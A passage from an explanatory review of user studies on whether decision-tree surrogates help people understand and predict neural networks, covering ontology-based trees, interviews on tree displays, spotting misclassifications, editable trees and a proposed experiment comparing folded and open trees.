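| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Say what would change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 seconds | 58 seconds |

The ontology helped with every task, although for the last one the gain in accuracy was clear only for loans. In the comparison task, participants also tended to find the trees built with the ontology easier to understand.

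Size can't explain this, because the two kinds of tree were almost equal on a measure that combines the number of leaves with the number of branches (2.89 and 2.63 for loans, 3.56 and 3.46 for heart disease). Larger trees did lead to slower and less accurate answers, as in Piltaver and colleagues' survey, but the ontology's advantage remained after the researchers controlled for size.

The last row matters most to a refused applicant. With ordinary TREPAN trees, people answered correctly only about half the time, even though the tree was in front of them. They also judged their own performance poorly. When judging statements about these trees, they rated their confidence at 4.1 out of 5 but got 22% of the statements wrong.

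All of these scores measure how well people used the tree, and predicting the network is harder. The loan trees built with the ontology agreed with their network in 92.6% of cases. If people apply such a tree correctly 94% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, they will predict the network's answer in about

0.94 × 0.926 + 0.06 × 0.074 = 87.5%

of cases. The second term covers the cases in which a mistake by the reader happens to cancel out a mistake by the tree. With TREPAN's 87% and a fidelity of 92.8%, the same calculation gives 81.7%, so the easier tree should still come out ahead.

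But the ontology also changes what people learn about the network. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the trees built with it couldn't mention either, however much the network relied on them. In the small loan tree, the program moved gender to the top partly because it is a more general, familiar concept than being married or self-employed. A regulator who read this tree could easily conclude that the network decides mainly by gender. Fidelity doesn't reveal this, since it fell by only 0.1 points on loans and 1.1 points on heart disease. Confalonieri and colleagues made the trees easier to use, but they didn't test whether readers correctly understood which features the network uses.

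### Looking for one's own branch

The participants in *EUCA* disagreed about trees. Some called the tree the most logical of the explanations and said it showed how the AI reached its decision. It seemed particularly good for telling similar birds apart. But several participants found even a tree with two features and two levels confusing or thought it had too much information. One said they would not use it to explain a decision to their family.

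Many participants looked only for the branch that applied to them, although the tree described the model's behaviour for everyone. One participant estimating a house price wanted the display to mark the house's position in the tree. Another suggested starting with the small tree and clicking on a branch to add more features and get a narrower price range, which is essentially folding. Another participant suggested hiding the whole tree behind an icon labelled "process".

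These wishes fit the finding that people answer quickly when they need only a short path. But participants also used the neighbouring branches to see what they could change or to compare their house with others, which is another reason to keep those branches open.

The interviews are useful for designing a display, but they don't show that such a display would work. The trees were drawings with made-up contents, and the researchers recorded what people said about them but didn't test whether people could predict what a model would do.

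### Spotting the network's mistakes

Wan and colleagues tested whether people could recognise wrong answers. They showed participants three pictures and asked which one the model had misclassified. Participants saw an explanation for each picture but not the model's final answer. For the neural-backed tree, the explanation was the path up to the last question, for example "animal (90%), mammal (95%)". Participants identified the misclassified picture in 237 of 600 responses with the tree, compared with 87 of 600 with saliency maps and class probabilities.

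Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better, but if participants had to choose, the tree's result is only slightly better than guessing. One picture in three was wrong, so guessing would have produced about 200 correct responses, compared with the tree's 237. The improvement is probably real, since chance alone would rarely add more than 23 if the responses were independent. The saliency maps' 87 is far below 200, which would mean that they misled people. If participants were free to skip the question, the comparison with guessing doesn't apply, and the totals partly reflect how willing people were to answer.

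The tree might have done better if participants had seen the whole path. About 37% of its errors happen at the last question, which the researchers had hidden, so nobody could have spotted those from the explanation.

Finding the other errors doesn't require much understanding of the model. If the path includes "mammal" and the picture shows a truck, anyone can see that something is wrong. A saliency map gives no such clue, because it usually highlights the main object whether or not the model has recognised it. A fairer comparison would show another group only the word "mammal". If that group did equally well, the benefit would come from naming a rough category, not from the tree.

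### Predicting the network's answers

The user study in *Editable XAI* scores participants' predictions against a network's rather than a tree's. The 43 participants, aged 19 to 30 and recruited through a university, predicted whether someone has a high income, whether a house is expensive and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had four or five features, and the trees had at most 16 leaves.

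The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One group could only read a tree extracted from a trained network. Another wrote and edited its own tree, which the program turned into a network. The third did the same with suggestions from the AI. For each of the 20 cases in a task, participants predicted the network's answer with the tree hidden, predicted it again with the tree visible, and then saw the network's answer and the correct one. The table gives the share of correct predictions before and after the tree appeared.

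| Task | Reading only | Editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

The group that only read the tree is the most relevant to surrogate trees, because its members were trying to understand a network that somebody else had trained. Their predictions improved by 10.5 points for income and 13.9 points for heart disease after they saw the tree, but hardly at all for house prices. No group made its second prediction without a tree, so some of the improvement may have come from trying the same case again.

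The readers also scored much lower than they should have if they had followed the trees exactly. On average across the study, the trees agreed with the networks in about 97% of cases, but the readers scored between 62% and 77%, so low fidelity was not the main problem.

One likely reason is that the tree contradicted what participants had just learned. The researchers had given them guideline rules based on different data from the network's, so that people and the AI would disagree. One participant objected that the tree predicted a low price for homes with more bedrooms, when more bedrooms should mean a high price. This participant may have understood the rule and still not believed that the network followed it. An accurate, readable tree might fail in the same way with a bank's loan officers, who also have strong views about applicants.

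The two groups that edited their trees did much better, even with the tree hidden. *Editable XAI* attributes this to the generation effect, in which people remember material better when they have produced it themselves. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." But these groups were also predicting different networks, built from their own rules.

The new networks weren't as good at the original task either. On the kind of data used to train the original network, average accuracy was 78.9% for the reading group's networks, 59.8% for those from editing alone, and 69.9% for those from editing with suggestions. On data that matched the guidelines, the reading group's networks were the least accurate at 49.5%, compared with 71.4% for editing alone and 75.7% for editing with suggestions.

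The study gives good evidence that people can predict the behavior of a network built from rules they wrote, but it can't show that editing helps them understand an existing network. To test that, both groups would have to predict the behavior of the same unchanged network after one group had read its tree and the other had tried to reconstruct the tree from examples.

### Testing a folded tree against an open one

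None of these studies compares a tree whose branches people can fold with the same tree fully open. *Editable XAI* compares editing with reading, and the evaluations of particular displays, such as Di Castro and Bertini's, didn't compare folded and open trees either. Piltaver and colleagues' results suggest the outcome would depend on the task. Folding might help people find a single path in a crowded picture, but people answering a question about the whole tree might leave an important branch closed.

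A good test would use one network and at least four groups of people. The first would get the full surrogate tree, the second the same tree with folding, and the third a tree pruned to the folded tree's starting size. The fourth would see only examples of the network's answers, to show how much people can learn without a tree. Everyone would then predict the network's answers to new cases, with cases where the network and the tree disagree appearing as often as they usually do.

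Participants should also predict how the network's output would change if a single input changed, and the researchers should check the predictions by running the network. In the loan example, this could reveal that participants wrongly believe the network uses missed payments. The researchers could also ask whether the network treats all 400 applicants with high debt alike. Participants who leave the node for those applicants folded may well say yes, and a record of their clicks would show whether they had opened it.

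Such a test needs more people than most of these studies had. Each group must give about 900 independent answers for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 80% to 85%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With 20 cases per person, that requires at least 45 people in each group. In practice it requires more, because someone who misreads the tree once is likely to misread it again.
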